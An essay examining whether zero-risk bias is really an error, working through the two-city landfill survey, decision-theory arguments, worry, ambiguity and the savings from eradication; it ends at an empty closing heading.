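# Is It Irrational to Prefer Eliminating a Risk? The Debate over Zero-Risk Bias

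## What zero-risk bias is and why it is called an error

Zero-risk bias is the preference for eliminating one part of a risk over an option that reduces total harm more. For example, a town shows this bias if it spends its whole road-safety budget on making one junction perfectly safe when spreading the money over ten junctions would prevent more crashes. Psychologists and economists have studied it since the 1980s, mostly with questionnaires about health and environmental hazards. Calling this preference a bias implies that it departs systematically from some standard of good judgment, and not everyone agrees that it does. Critics of zero-risk choices point to the harm that the other option would have prevented. Defenders reply that eliminating a risk can bring benefits that reducing it cannot, such as an end to worry or to the expense of monitoring.

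### The two-city case

The usual illustration is a survey question from Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther's *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste* (1993). Two cities have landfills that leak into the groundwater. The leaks cause 8 cases of cancer a year in the larger city, which has 2 million people, and 4 in the smaller, which has 1 million. Respondents had to rank three ways of spending a limited cleanup budget. The zero-risk option cleans up the smaller city's landfill completely and the larger city's only in part. This option prevented as many cases as either of the other two in the version shown to half the respondents, and one fewer in the version shown to the rest.

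| Option | Cases left in larger city (from 8) | Cases left in smaller city (from 4) | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial cleanup of both | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Concentrate on the larger city | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Zero-risk option, equal version | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Zero-risk option, worse version | 7 | 0 | 5 |

Baron and colleagues mailed the questionnaire to six groups with an interest in Superfund, the US program for cleaning up hazardous waste sites: legislators, judges, environmentalists, economists, experts on waste policy, and chief executives of oil and chemical companies. They got 433 replies. Return rates ranged from 8.9% among the legislators to 44.5% among the judges. The researchers did not regard the samples as representative.

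When the options had equal totals, 18% of respondents ranked the zero-risk option first. When the zero-risk option was worse, 11% ranked it first and 42% did not rank it last. Legislators, judges and environmentalists showed the preference most often, and economists and waste experts showed it least often.

Popular accounts often give only the 42%, which is easy to misread as the share of people who chose the zero-risk option. Most of that group (31 of the 42 percentage points) ranked it second. Someone ranking the three options at random would put any given one first a third of the time and keep it out of last place two thirds of the time, so all three of the survey's figures are below chance. The 42% is still meaningful because a person who simply counts cases has no reason to rank the worse option anywhere but last, though nobody can tell how much of it is due to inattention. The equal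 version gives no sign of a general preference for zero risk, and ranking the option first there harms nobody anyway, since it only breaks a tie.

Baron and colleagues warned that a mail questionnaire cannot show why people answered as they did, and that conclusions about bias must therefore stay tentative until more careful laboratory work supports them.

### The argument for "error"

The standard they had in mind was consequentialist, meaning that the best choice is the one with the best overall consequences. Applied to the worse version of the two-city case, the argument has four premises:

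1. The aim of the cleanup is to prevent cases of cancer.
2. A case counts equally wherever it occurs.
3. The stated numbers are right.
4. Nothing else differs between the options.

Given all four premises, an option that prevents 6 cases is better than one that prevents 5, and ranking them the other way round is a mistake. The inference is hard to fault, so anyone who defends the zero-risk option has to dispute a premise. Someone who appeals to fairness between the cities denies that cases count equally wherever they occur. Someone who distrusts the estimates of residual risk (the risk that remains after a measure) denies that the stated numbers are right. Savings on monitoring would mean that the options differ in some other way. Relief from worry would be another aim besides preventing cases.

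The same standard applies to uncertain outcomes through expected harm, the sum of possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. Each resident of the two cities starts with a 4-in-a-million chance per year of getting cancer from the landfill. With populations of 2 million and 1 million, that makes 8 plus 4, or 12 expected cases a year. The worse zero-risk option lowers the risk to 3.5 in a million in the larger city and to zero in the smaller, leaving 7 cases. Each alternative leaves 6. Eliminating a risk gets no extra weight in the sum, so going from 4 cases to 0 in one city counts exactly as much as going from 8 to 4 in the other.

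### Why zero attracts

People do not generally weight outcomes by their probabilities. In Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), 78% of one group chose a sure $30 over an 80% chance of $45, but 58% of another group chose a 20% chance of $45 over a 25% chance of $30. The second choice differs from the first only in that both probabilities are a quarter as large, which should make no difference to someone who weights outcomes by their probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman call this the certainty effect: cutting the probability of an outcome by a given factor has more impact when the outcome was certain than when it was only probable.

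Their explanation is that people act as if they replaced each probability p with a decision weight w(p). An impossible event gets a weight of zero, and small probabilities get weights larger than themselves, so w rises steeply just above zero and then flattens. Lowering a risk from 1% to zero therefore removes a weight of w(0.01), while lowering it from 2% to 1% removes a smaller weight, w(0.02) − w(0.01), even though expected harm falls by the same amount in both cases.

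What counts as "the risk" depends on how someone describes it. Tversky and Kahneman cite an unpublished study by Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein about a hypothetical vaccine that cuts the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People found the vaccine more attractive when it was described as fully protecting against one of two equally likely virus strains than when it was described as working in half of all cases, though the chance of falling ill is 10% either way. Insurance that covers fire but not flood has the same structure. Tversky and Kahneman call the sense of security that such descriptions give "an illusion of conditional framing", and they judged the contrast between people's attitudes to eliminating and to reducing risk "difficult to justify on normative grounds". They left open whether people value elimination too much or reduction too little.

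The two-city case resembles the vaccine case, except that the vaccinated person faces both strains, while each landfill threatens different people. For a resident of the smaller city, the landfill risk really would be eliminated, and wanting that is plain self-interest. A planner who is responsible for both cities but looks at them one at a time has only the illusion of eliminating the risk.

### Why caution does not justify the choice

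Ordinary risk aversion does not explain the choice of the zero-risk option. It means preferring a sure outcome to a gamble with an equal or somewhat better average, and few theorists regard it as an error. But the zero-risk option does not offer a sure outcome. It eliminates the risk from the smaller city's landfill, but the two cities together still have an average of 7 cases a year. If cases strike independently, the chance of a year with no cases in either city is about 1 in 1,100 under the zero-risk option and about 1 in 400 under the alternatives. Very bad years are also more likely under the zero-risk option, so a risk-averse planner would prefer the alternatives.

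Some philosophers hold that a rational person may give certainty extra weight, beyond ordinary risk aversion. They usually start from a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Expected utility theory, the orthodox account of rational choice, ranks options by the value of their outcomes weighted by probability, and no assignment of values is consistent with both preferences. A review of the philosopher Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists three responses: reject the theory, call the preferences irrational, or redescribe the choices to fit the theory.

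Buchak rejects the theory. As Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality*, a rational agent may care about "global" properties of an act, such as how bad its worst possible outcome is. In her alternative, the agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. With only two possible outcomes this comes to

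u(bad) + r(p) × [u(good) − u(bad)],

where u is the value of an outcome and p is the chance of the good one. A cautious agent has an r(p) smaller than p except at the ends. But r never falls as p rises. So if two acts have the same two possible outcomes, the act with the lower chance of the bad one never comes out behind, however much the agent cares about certainty. Buchak's theory could justify paying extra to finish off a risk when that risk is all there is. It gives no support to someone who removes one part and thereby leaves the overall chance of the bad outcome higher.

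Whether the theory handles even the Allais choices is disputed. Thoma and Weisberg argue in *Risk writ large* (2017) that it has trouble with them once the agent takes all the other risks in life into account, and Buchak replied in *Replies to Commentators* (2017). The dispute does not affect the case of the planner with two landfills.

### Does fairness help?

Perhaps respondents were thinking about fairness between the two cities. We can check this against the risk each option leaves in each city. Both cities start at 4 cases per million people. Partial cleanup of both leaves 2 per million in each. Concentrating on the larger city leaves 1.5 there and 3 in the smaller one. The worse zero-risk option leaves 3.5 in the larger city and 0 in the smaller one.

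The two cities start out equally badly off, and the zero-risk option opens the widest gap between them of any option on the list. It also leaves the worse-off city worse off than any other option would. A respondent who cares about either kind of fairness should therefore rank it last, as should one who counts cases. The option also produces the widest gap in the equal version, 3 against 0, which may partly explain why so few people ranked it first there, though the survey cannot confirm this.

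One idea of fairness does favor zero, namely that everyone has a claim to completely clean water and the more people who get it, the better. A million people get it under the zero-risk option, and nobody does under the alternatives. But a planner who followed only this rule would have to be indifferent between leaving the other city at 3.5 per million and leaving it at 1.5. The rule therefore seems to restate the preference for zero rather than give a reason for it.

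### One bias or several?

A single survey question is weak evidence of a general human tendency. Elisabeth Schneider and four colleagues ran four studies, published in Zeitschrift für Psychologie's *Applied Psychological Measurement* (2017), to test whether the preference was an artifact of how researchers measured it.

In their first study, 121 students each received a piece of candy and could double it or lose it by drawing a ball from each of two pots. A losing ball from either pot meant losing the candy. One pot held 2 losing balls out of 40, and the other held 8 or 12 out of 40. Before drawing, a student could remove both losing balls from the safer pot, which left a 20% or 30% chance of losing overall, or remove all but 2 from the riskier pot, which left just under 10%. Only 14.0% chose the first option, which eliminated the risk from one pot. The same students then read about a company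 that might relocate them to one of two sites, away from family and friends. The percentages were the same as in the lottery, but 47.1% chose to eliminate the smaller risk and leave the larger one unchanged. Whether the larger risk was 20% or 30% made no detectable difference in either task, which suggests that students who chose to eliminate the smaller risk were not considering the total risk.

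When 40 other students read about the lottery on paper instead of playing it, 37.5% took the zero-risk option, compared with 14.0% of those who played. Schneider and colleagues think this is because the paper version is more abstract, so people fall back on a simple rule instead of thinking the problem through as they do with the pots in front of them. This remains a guess, because they did not measure how abstractly anyone was thinking and the comparison is between separate studies. The evidence that subject matter affects the choice is stronger, because the third study randomly assigned 115 people to different versions of it. In the social version, 40.0% chose the zero-risk option, compared with 33.3% in the financial version and 10.7% in the health version.

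That study also had a lottery in which participants divided 10 losing balls between two pots that each held 50 winning balls. The researchers counted putting all the losing balls in one pot as a zero-risk choice, and 31.3% of participants did so. But this is the best choice, winning 83.3% of the time against 82.6% for an even split, so the 31.3% should not count as evidence of error.

The fourth study put 50 students in the position of a first aider with two crash victims. Full attention would cut one victim's risk of death from 30% to 5%, or the other's from 5% to zero. Only 2 students (4%) gave everything to the less injured person. On average, the students gave about 70% of their time and dressings to the person in greater danger, and many mentioned fairness. Equal treatment seems to have mattered more to them than equal results, since giving everything to the person in greater danger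 would have left both victims with a 5% risk.

The preference appeared in every task, at rates from 4.0% to 47.1%, but people's choices in one task had no statistically significant relation to their choices in the other. In the first study, 11 of the 17 students who took the zero-risk option in the candy lottery also took it in the relocation story, compared with 46 of the other 104. This difference suggests some consistency, and a weak link may well exist, but even a moderately strong one would very probably have shown up in a sample of 121. The editors of the journal issue concluded that the bias is "a state rather than a stable trait".

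If so, "zero-risk bias" names a pattern in choices, and different causes may produce it in different settings. Participants' written reasons fit this reading. Some who faced a financial choice wanted to eliminate one danger so that they could put all their energy into the other. In the lottery with the 10 losing balls, most of those who put the losing balls in a single pot chose the pot they would draw from first, and some said they wanted to get the tension over with.

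## Relief from worry as a reason to eliminate a risk

A count of cancer cases leaves out worry. People who live near a leaking landfill may worry for years, even if they never fall ill, and that worry is itself a harm. If the worry ends only when the risk is gone, eliminating the risk has a benefit that reducing it does not, and a planner who cares about the residents should count that benefit along with the cases prevented.

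The legal scholar Cass Sunstein opens *Probability Neglect* (2002) with a remark by John Weingart that supports the psychological half of this defense. Weingart writes that "degrees of unlikeliness seem to provide no comfort" to someone predisposed to worry. Only proof that harm is impossible would help, and he adds that nobody can give it.

### How much worry would it take?

In the two-city case, the worse version of the zero-risk option leaves 7 cases a year, one more than the alternatives, but it frees the smaller city's 1 million residents from worry about their landfill. Suppose, for illustration, that preventing a case is worth $10 million. Then the zero-risk option is better if relief from that worry is worth more than $10 a year to each of those residents.

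Ten dollars a year per resident is not much. At $10 million a case, a 4-in-a-million chance of cancer amounts to a loss of $40 a year for each resident, so the worry only has to be a quarter as bad as the risk. But the $10 is an average, so if only one resident in ten worries about the landfill, peace of mind has to be worth $100 a year to each resident who worries.

The calculation also assumes that people in the larger city worry just as much at a risk of 1.5 in a million as at 3.5. If worry instead shrinks in proportion to risk, total worry is proportional to the total number of cases. The zero-risk option then leaves 7/12 of the original worry and each alternative leaves 6/12, so counting worry slightly favors the alternatives.

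Real worry could be a mixture. Say that the landfill worry costs each resident W dollars a year before any cleanup, that a fraction f of it depends only on there being some risk, and that the rest is proportional to the risk. The zero-risk option then beats the alternatives if

(1.25f − 0.25) × W > $10.

With f = 1, this gives the original $10. With f = 0.5, the worry has to cost each resident about $27 a year. If f is 0.2 or less, no amount of worry is enough. So the defense can hold if some of the worry is proportional, as long as a good part of it is all-or-nothing.

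In the equal version of the scenario, where every option prevents 6 cases, people who give even a little weight to a worry that ends only when a risk is gone should rank the zero-risk option first. Only 18% of Baron and colleagues' respondents did. Most respondents either didn't think about worry or considered something else, such as fairness between the cities, more important.

### What people offer for the last step

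Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987), in *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks*, tried to measure how much people value the last step to zero risk. Interviewers questioned over 1,500 shoppers at a mall and a hardware store in Greensboro, North Carolina. Each shopper looked at a fictitious insecticide or toilet bowl cleaner with a realistic label, and learned that every 10,000 bottles caused 15 injuries of one kind and 15 of another, such as inhalation poisoning and skin poisoning. The shoppers then said how much they would pay above the current price ($10 for the insecticide, $2 for the cleaner) for safer versions. The table gives the average extra amount for each successive cut of 5 injuries per 10,000 bottles in both risks.

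| Product and household | From 15 to 10 | From 10 to 5 | From 5 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecticide, no young children | $1.04 | $0.34 | $2.41 |
| Insecticide, young children | $1.84 | $0.54 | $5.71 |
| Toilet bowl cleaner, no young children | $0.65 | $0.19 | $0.83 |
| Toilet bowl cleaner, young children | $0.99 | $0.24 | $0.99 |

All four groups offered far more for the last cut than for the middle one, and at most 11% of any group did the opposite. Viscusi and colleagues call the extra amount people pay to bring a risk to zero a certainty premium.

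Its size is harder to estimate. In the researchers' economic model, each further cut is worth less than the one before, partly because the buyer has less money left. But spending another dollar on insecticide makes nobody noticeably poorer, so equal cuts should be worth almost the same, and the fall from $1.04 to $0.34 is hard to explain. Perhaps many shoppers were not paying close attention to the numbers. A cautious approach is to value all three cuts at the average of the first two, about $0.69 each, for a total of $2.06. The shoppers in the first row offered $3.78, which leaves a premium of about $1.72, or a little over four fifths of the value of the risk reduction.

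In the two-city case, worry only had to be a quarter as bad as the risk for the zero-risk option to be justified. If the whole premium were relief from worry, and if it carried over from insecticide to landfills, the option would easily meet that threshold. Those are big assumptions, and Viscusi and colleagues did not design their survey to measure how much the wider population would pay. But the comparison shows that the case for the zero-risk option depends heavily on what the premium consists of.

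The researchers offer three explanations for the premium people place on eliminating a risk. Eliminating it may spare people anxiety and the need to think about it, which the researchers regard as consistent with rational behavior. Or people may overestimate small risks but judge zero correctly, and so overestimate the reduction. Or they may attach decision weights to probabilities, as Tversky and Kahneman proposed, with a sharp drop at zero. Only the relief from anxiety and from having to think about the risk would be a further benefit for a planner to count. If the premium comes from overestimated probabilities, people are paying for protection they will not get.

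### One worry or several?

Viscusi and colleagues doubted that anxiety was the main cause. If buyers want to stop worrying about whether a product will hurt them, they should offer more to eliminate both of its risks than the sum of their offers to eliminate each one, because removing only one does little to relieve the worry. The offer for both was not significantly different from the sum in any of the four groups. For insecticide, households without young children offered $2.05 to eliminate inhalation poisonings, $1.85 to eliminate skin poisonings and $3.78 to eliminate both, slightly less than the sum of $3.90.

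This evidence is weaker than it looks. Families with young children offered to pay $1.11 more for an insecticide free of both risks than for the two separate improvements, but with only 113 such families, the standard error was $1.27. The study could easily have missed an extra premium of a dollar or two.

Ritov, Baron and Hershey (1993), in *Framing effects in the evaluation of multiple risk reduction*, did find that people placed extra value on reducing a risk to zero. Their subjects, who also answered hypothetical questions about small risks, valued this even more when another risk would go to zero as well. They valued elimination less if part of the source remained. People would answer this way if they wanted to put the whole matter out of their minds, which is hard to do when there is still a reminder of it.

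But the wording of the options also affected people's choices. They chose between a large reduction in one risk and smaller reductions in two, with the same total effect. When the options were described as improvements on the present situation, people preferred to reduce both risks equally, unless one of them could go to zero. When the same options were described as shortfalls from a risk-free ideal, more people were indifferent. The worry people will feel afterwards should not depend much on such wording. Ritov and colleagues explain their findings by the reference points from which people measure gains and losses.

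The worry explanation is also consistent with the Greensboro result if people worry about each hazard separately. Someone who is afraid of both breathing in the spray and getting it on their skin has two worries, and would value ending either one. The defense of the zero-risk option already depends on this assumption, because a clean landfill still leaves the neighbors exposed to every other cause of cancer. But the assumption also makes the worry explanation hard to distinguish from the explanation that people overestimate small probabilities. People who do so would overestimate each one separately and offer the same kind of prices.

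Another result from Greensboro does not fit all-or-nothing worry, since someone who worries only about whether there is a risk should hardly mind a small increase in it. When interviewers asked shoppers about a version of the product that raised each risk from 15 to 16 injuries per 10,000 bottles, between 61.5% and 77.2% of them, depending on the group, considered it too risky to buy.

### Does worry follow the odds?

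Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012), in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, measured worry directly instead of inferring it from prices. They ran an insurance experiment with large sums at stake and very small probabilities of loss. When participants did not know the exact probability, worry influenced how much they would pay far more than their own estimates of the probability did. Making the loss 1,000 times as likely had almost no effect on the payments. If worry explains those payments, it cannot have been close to proportional to the risk.

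That helps the defense, but Schade and colleagues also found that many people did not want to pay anything for insurance, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. Some people may treat a small enough risk as zero. If most of the two cities' 3 million residents stopped worrying once their risk fell to, say, 2 in a million, partial cleanup of both landfills would reassure them and prevent more cancer as well. The defense therefore holds only if worry stops suddenly at zero risk, or at least at a risk below the level that a partial cleanup can reach.

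*Determinants of Priority for Risk Reduction* (Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther, 2000) surveyed 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis, whom it treated as experts, and 150 nonexperts. The survey asked about worry, about the probability and badness of various risks, and about how much priority people and governments should give to reducing them. Differences in worry largely explained why some respondents wanted more action than others. Worry depended largely on how probable people thought the harm was, and the experts gave lower probabilities than the nonexperts. A second study, of 91 nonexperts, produced the same main findings.

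So worry seems to drive much of the demand for action, which is consistent with the defense. But worry also varies with perceived probability, which it would not do if it were purely all-or-nothing. This is hard to reconcile with the insurance experiment, unless people notice that one hazard is more likely than another but have little sense of how much more likely. The two-city argument also depends on how worry changes as a single risk approaches zero, and comparing different hazards does not show that.

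### Should government pay to relieve unfounded fear?

*Trouble in Happyville* (Portney, 1992) describes a town that fears a harmless contaminant, unlike the two-city case, in which the landfills do cause cancer. Paul Portney, then at the research institute Resources for the Future, asks readers to imagine that they are the town's director of environmental protection. All 1,000 adults in the town believe that a natural contaminant in the drinking water may be causing cancer, and each would truly pay $1,000 a year to remove it. The world's top ten risk assessors, several of whom work for an activist group against environmental cancer, would stake their reputations on the contaminant being harmless. The director has explained this repeatedly and skillfully, but the residents distrust all government officials and remain frightened. Portney asks whether the annual benefits of removing the contaminant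 are $1 million, zero, or something in between.

Economists generally measure benefits by willingness to pay, which puts the benefit here at $1 million. But the residents think they are buying protection from cancer as well as peace of mind, and the treatment system can give them only peace of mind. Unless they would pay the full $1,000 for peace of mind alone, the benefit is somewhere between zero and $1 million.

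People sometimes demand cleanup for reasons other than fear. In a 1993 survey by Baron and colleagues, 17% of respondents would have made a company clean up waste "regardless of the cost" even though it lay far from any settlement and could not harm people. The researchers noted that some of these respondents may have been thinking of animals.

Adler (2004), in *Fear Assessment*, proposes to measure fear separately. Agencies already know how to price minor ailments such as headaches and coughs. Under his proposal, they would also predict how many days of fear a regulation will prevent and multiply that number by a standard price per fear-day, which researchers would obtain from interviews. This would separate the cost of being afraid from mistaken beliefs about cancer. At an illustrative $20 per fear-day, the zero-risk option in the two-city case would have to spare each resident of the smaller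 city half a day of fear a year to be worth choosing, assuming that partial cleanup relieved no fear. An agency would not need to make that assumption, because it would predict the fear-days left under every option.

Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, also treat reassurance as a real benefit, although their main complaint is that frightened people spend too much on tiny risks. They write that squad cars may be better than mounted police at catching criminals, but the sound of hooves at night does more to calm the public. Fear can also lead people to act in harmful ways. Sunstein gives the example of people who refuse to fly after a crash because they do not want to feel anxious on the plane, even though some admit that the risk is exceedingly small. Those who drive instead are in more danger. A measure that merely reassured them could save lives, though Zeckhauser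 and Sunstein warn that heavy airport security might lead more people to drive.

Even if fear counts as a harm, relieving it puts a burden on someone. Portney asks what should happen if the contaminant came from industry and someone sued the polluter. Would a reader who put the benefits at $1 million also support $1 million a year in damages for a substance that the best experts consider harmless? Letting frightened people buy their own filter is different from charging somebody else for it. In the two-city case, the burden falls on the larger city, which has three or four more cancer cases a year under the worse zero-risk option than under the alternatives, while the smaller city has two or three fewer.

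Informing people would be a cheaper way to relieve their worry than eliminating the risk, if it worked. Worry depends partly on how likely people think the harm is, so correcting their estimates should calm some of them. But *Exposure Therapy*, a post on the economics blog Bet On It, points out that many people remain extremely afraid even after they accept the facts. The post recommends exposure therapy, which psychologists use to treat severe anxiety. Other people, like the residents of Happyville, never accept the facts.

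Distrust can also keep the elimination of a risk from relieving worry. Residents who do not believe officials when they call the water harmless may not believe them when they say the filter is working. Portney's residents are willing to pay for the filter, so they presumably trust it, but residents of a real town might not.

Cheaper ways of reducing worry weaken the case for elimination, even if they work only partly. Suppose the landfill worry costs each resident $16 a year and is entirely all-or-nothing, so the zero-risk option passes the $10 test. If an information campaign could halve the worry in both cities, the cleanup would relieve only the remaining $8, and the option would fail.

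People who stop worrying about the landfill may also start worrying about another hazard, such as pesticides. The cleanup would then relieve less worry overall than a survey about landfills would suggest. Hypothetical questions cannot detect this, because no hazard actually goes away. Researchers would have to ask residents how anxious they are in general, before the cleanup and again some time afterwards. If two thirds of the relief were lost this way, the landfill worry would have to cost each resident $30 a year, instead of $10, to justify the extra case of cancer.

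## Doubtful estimates and the cost of keeping watch

The survey question about the two cities gives the exact number of cases each cleanup will prevent. A real planner would have only forecasts, and might prefer complete cleanup because it seems to depend less on their accuracy. People who argue this way may mean that partial measures tend to achieve less than forecast, or that not knowing the odds is bad in itself. Any planner who wants to prevent cancer should care about such shortfalls, but theorists disagree about whether unknown odds should matter at all.

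### When partial cleanup falls short

Suppose that partial cleanup delivers only a fraction f of its promised reduction, while complete cleanup delivers all of it. The alternatives use only partial cleanup, so they prevent 6f cases a year. The worse zero-risk option prevents all 4 cases in the smaller city and f cases in the larger one. It prevents more cases than the alternatives if 4 + f is greater than 6f, which is true when f is below 0.8. If partial cleanup delivers half of its promised reduction, for example, the zero-risk option prevents 4.5 cases and the alternatives prevent 3.

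This is ordinary expected-harm reasoning with a corrected estimate. In the equal version of the question, the zero-risk option prevents 4 + 2f cases, which is more than the other options prevent whenever f is below 1. Anyone who distrusted partial cleanup even slightly should therefore have ranked it first, but only 18% of respondents did. Some of that 18% may have reasoned this way. The questionnaire left room for explanations, but Baron and colleagues received few.

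Being unsure about f does not by itself justify the zero-risk option, because both totals are linear in f and so only its average matters. A planner who thinks f is equally likely to be 0.7 or 1 should expect the alternatives to prevent 5.1 cases and the zero-risk option 4.85. To prefer the zero-risk option, the planner needs some reason, such as a record of past projects, to think partial cleanups fall short by more than a fifth on average.

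Doubt about the size of the hazard is an even weaker reason to choose the zero-risk option. If the leaks cause twice as many cancers as estimated, that option leaves 14 cases and the alternatives leave 12. If only the smaller city's figure is wrong, the zero-risk option leaves the fewest cases only when the true number there is above 6, rather than the estimated 4.

The weak point in the argument is the assumption that complete cleanup is reliable. If complete cleanup delivers a fraction g of its promised risk reduction and partial cleanup delivers a fraction f, complete cleanup is better only if g is more than 1.25 times f. It is still worse if both fall short by the same proportion. Whether complete cleanup has such an advantage depends on the method. Digging up the waste removes the source, while a pump works only as long as someone maintains it. But the last barrels may be the hardest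 to find, in which case complete cleanup is more likely to fall short.

### Unknown odds

Ambiguity is uncertainty about what the probabilities themselves are. Daniel Ellsberg published the standard example in 1961. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. You name a color, draw a ball from either urn, and win $100 if the colors match. Most people would rather draw from the urn with the known proportion, whichever color they name. No probabilities can justify this, because red and black would each need to have less than a 50% chance in the other urn, but the two chances have to add up to 100%.

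Schade and colleagues found a similar dislike of ambiguity in their insurance experiment. When participants did not know the exact probability of a loss, fewer refused to pay anything for insurance, and those who would pay offered more than when the probability was exact. Giving a doubtful estimate less weight is reasonable, but these participants hardly reacted to a thousandfold increase in the probability, which makes sense only if the estimate is worthless.

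Ambiguity does not always make people want more protection. *The Effect of Ambiguity on Risk Management Choices* reports an experiment in which ambiguous increases in the probability of loss made people more likely to buy insurance. But when they could not buy insurance, they spent less on precautions if the probability was ambiguous than if they knew it. Cleaning up a landfill is a precaution, though one could speculate that complete cleanup appeals to people as insurance does, because they expect it to work whatever the odds are.

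### Is it rational to plan for the worst?

People who want a rule for such situations often turn to maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The simplest form of the rule gives no reason to prefer either of Ellsberg's urns, because the worst outcome with both is winning nothing. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a version that does, in which the chooser considers a range of probabilities and judges each option by its lowest expected value within that range. If the chance of red in the unknown urn could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, a bet on red is worth $40 at worst, compared with $50 for the known urn.

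This version of the rule can change the planner's decision. If f could be anything from 0.7 to 1, the zero-risk option prevents 4.7 cases at worst and the alternatives prevent 4.2, so maximin favors the zero-risk option, even though the alternatives do better if f averages 0.85. Maximin favors it only because the example assumes that complete cleanup always delivers its full benefit. If complete cleanup might also deliver just 70% of that benefit, the zero-risk option prevents 3.5 cases at worst and loses. It also loses if the planner is unsure how harmful the leaks are, because it leaves 7 cases for every 6 that the alternatives leave, and that gap grows if the leaks turn out to be worse.

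Many economists think that ambiguity should make no difference. They follow the statistician Leonard Savage, who treated a probability as a person's degree of belief, which can be about anything, even an event that happens only once. On this view, ambiguity is just the feeling that some information is missing. People should get the information if it is worth getting, and otherwise act on their best estimate. One argument for this view is that anyone facing the unknown urn can toss a fair coin to decide which color to name. This gives them exactly a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so they have no reason to pay extra for the known urn.

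The coin works only because a bettor can take either side, which a planner cannot do with the landfill. Defenders of the distinction between risk and uncertainty also argue that some best estimates deserve no trust. Sunstein's *‘We simply do not know’* (2024) takes its title from John Maynard Keynes, who thought there was no scientific basis for calculating the probability of, for instance, a European war. Sunstein also cites the philosopher Jon Elster's example of a political scientist who could be made to name a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, though nobody would want to act on the number. Sunstein accepts that we can infer probabilities from the choices of people, and of his two Labradors, but denies that this means either people or dogs have good grounds for those probabilities.

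I find neither side's examples decisive for landfills. Engineers can compare the results of earlier cleanups with what their designers promised, so a planner has much better grounds for estimating f than anyone has for predicting Norwegian politics a thousand years from now.

### When worst-case reasoning makes sense

In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein criticizes people for fixating on the worst case, but he makes an exception for situations in which nobody can assign probabilities. He writes that it is reasonable then to follow maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case. He thought the anthrax letters of 2001 might have been such a situation.

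His later work narrows the exception. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general because it is likely to reduce well-being. He lists four conditions under which it becomes attractive. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can already handle two of them, in which the worst outcome is either fairly likely or so bad that even a tiny chance of it matters. The other two are that very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones, and that regulators cannot assign probabilities at all. *Averting Catastrophe* (Sunstein, 2021) applies the idea to pandemics and climate change, where officials may lack crucial information and the worst case may be disastrous.

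In the 2024 article, Sunstein adds further conditions for using maximin, building on an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. One option will bring you either $100 or a bullet, and the other will bring you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second option is plainly better, since you give up little to avoid something terrible. Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, and when following the rule does not require giving up a great deal. Without the second condition, a society facing many hazards of unknown probability could spend everything on one of them and have nothing left to address a very bad outcome with a 90% chance of happening.

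Not everyone will accept even this limited role for maximin. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) notes that decision science has no consensus method for uncertain catastrophes. But the two-city case does not depend on that dispute. The survey question states the landfills' small risk exactly, no option leads to catastrophe, and choosing the zero-risk option results in one more case of cancer a year. Someone can favor drastic action against an unknown chance of disaster and still think it a mistake to spend money removing the last few cases per million in one city.

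### What a planner saves by reaching zero

Even a planner who trusts every estimate may have a reason to eliminate a risk entirely, because doing so may eventually end the work of managing it. A landfill that still leaks needs someone to test the groundwater, maintain the equipment and decide every few years whether to do more.

In the two-city case, the savings on monitoring and upkeep at the smaller landfill have to be worth more than preventing the extra case of cancer each year. At the illustrative $10 million per case, they would have to exceed $10 million a year, which seems like a lot for one site. The planner saves nothing at the larger city's landfill, because it leaks under every option. But the planner can add the value of relief from worry to the savings. If that relief is worth $6 million a year to the smaller city's residents, the savings only have to exceed $4 million.

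Eradicating smallpox saved far more than it cost. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Eradication versus control*, distinguishes between controlling a disease, eliminating it from one area and eradicating it everywhere. In 1967, smallpox had been eliminated from rich countries but still killed 1.5 to 2 million people in poor ones. International donors spent about $100 million over roughly ten years to help eradicate it, and Barrett puts the benefit to the world at about $1.35 billion a year. With future benefits discounted at 3% a year, the total benefit is about 450 times what donors spent. But donors paid only about a third of the cost of eliminating the disease in poor countries, which paid the rest themselves. Counting the full cost lowers the ratio to roughly 150 to 1.

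Much of that gain came from preventing illness, which counts as a benefit by any standard. The United States is a better test of the argument about savings, because it had already eliminated smallpox at home. It saved about $150 million a year just by no longer having to vaccinate people. At the same discount rate, those savings were worth about $5 billion, or 50 times the whole international contribution.

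Barrett's explanation is that the last step pays a "dividend". When a country already vaccinates so many people that slightly more vaccination would wipe out the disease, the extra effort prevents few infections in the short run, but once the disease is gone everywhere, nobody has to pay for vaccination again. If vaccination costs $30 million a year, never having to pay that again is worth $1 billion at a 3% discount rate. In *Optimal Disease Eradication*, Barrett and Hoel (2007) use a mathematical model to show that when eradication is feasible, the best policy is either a low vaccination rate or eradication. Stopping just short of eradication is never best, because it means paying nearly the full cost of vaccination forever.

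Reaching zero has a special benefit for an infectious disease that it does not have for the landfills. The disease can spread again from a few remaining cases, so a country has to keep vaccinating to hold it down, but cancer cases from a landfill do not cause more cancer cases. The United States also had to keep vaccinating after it had eliminated smallpox within its borders, because travelers could bring the disease back. The savings from ending vaccination depended on eliminating the disease everywhere, whereas the zero-risk option eliminates the risk at one landfill and leaves some at the other.

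### The price of the last cases

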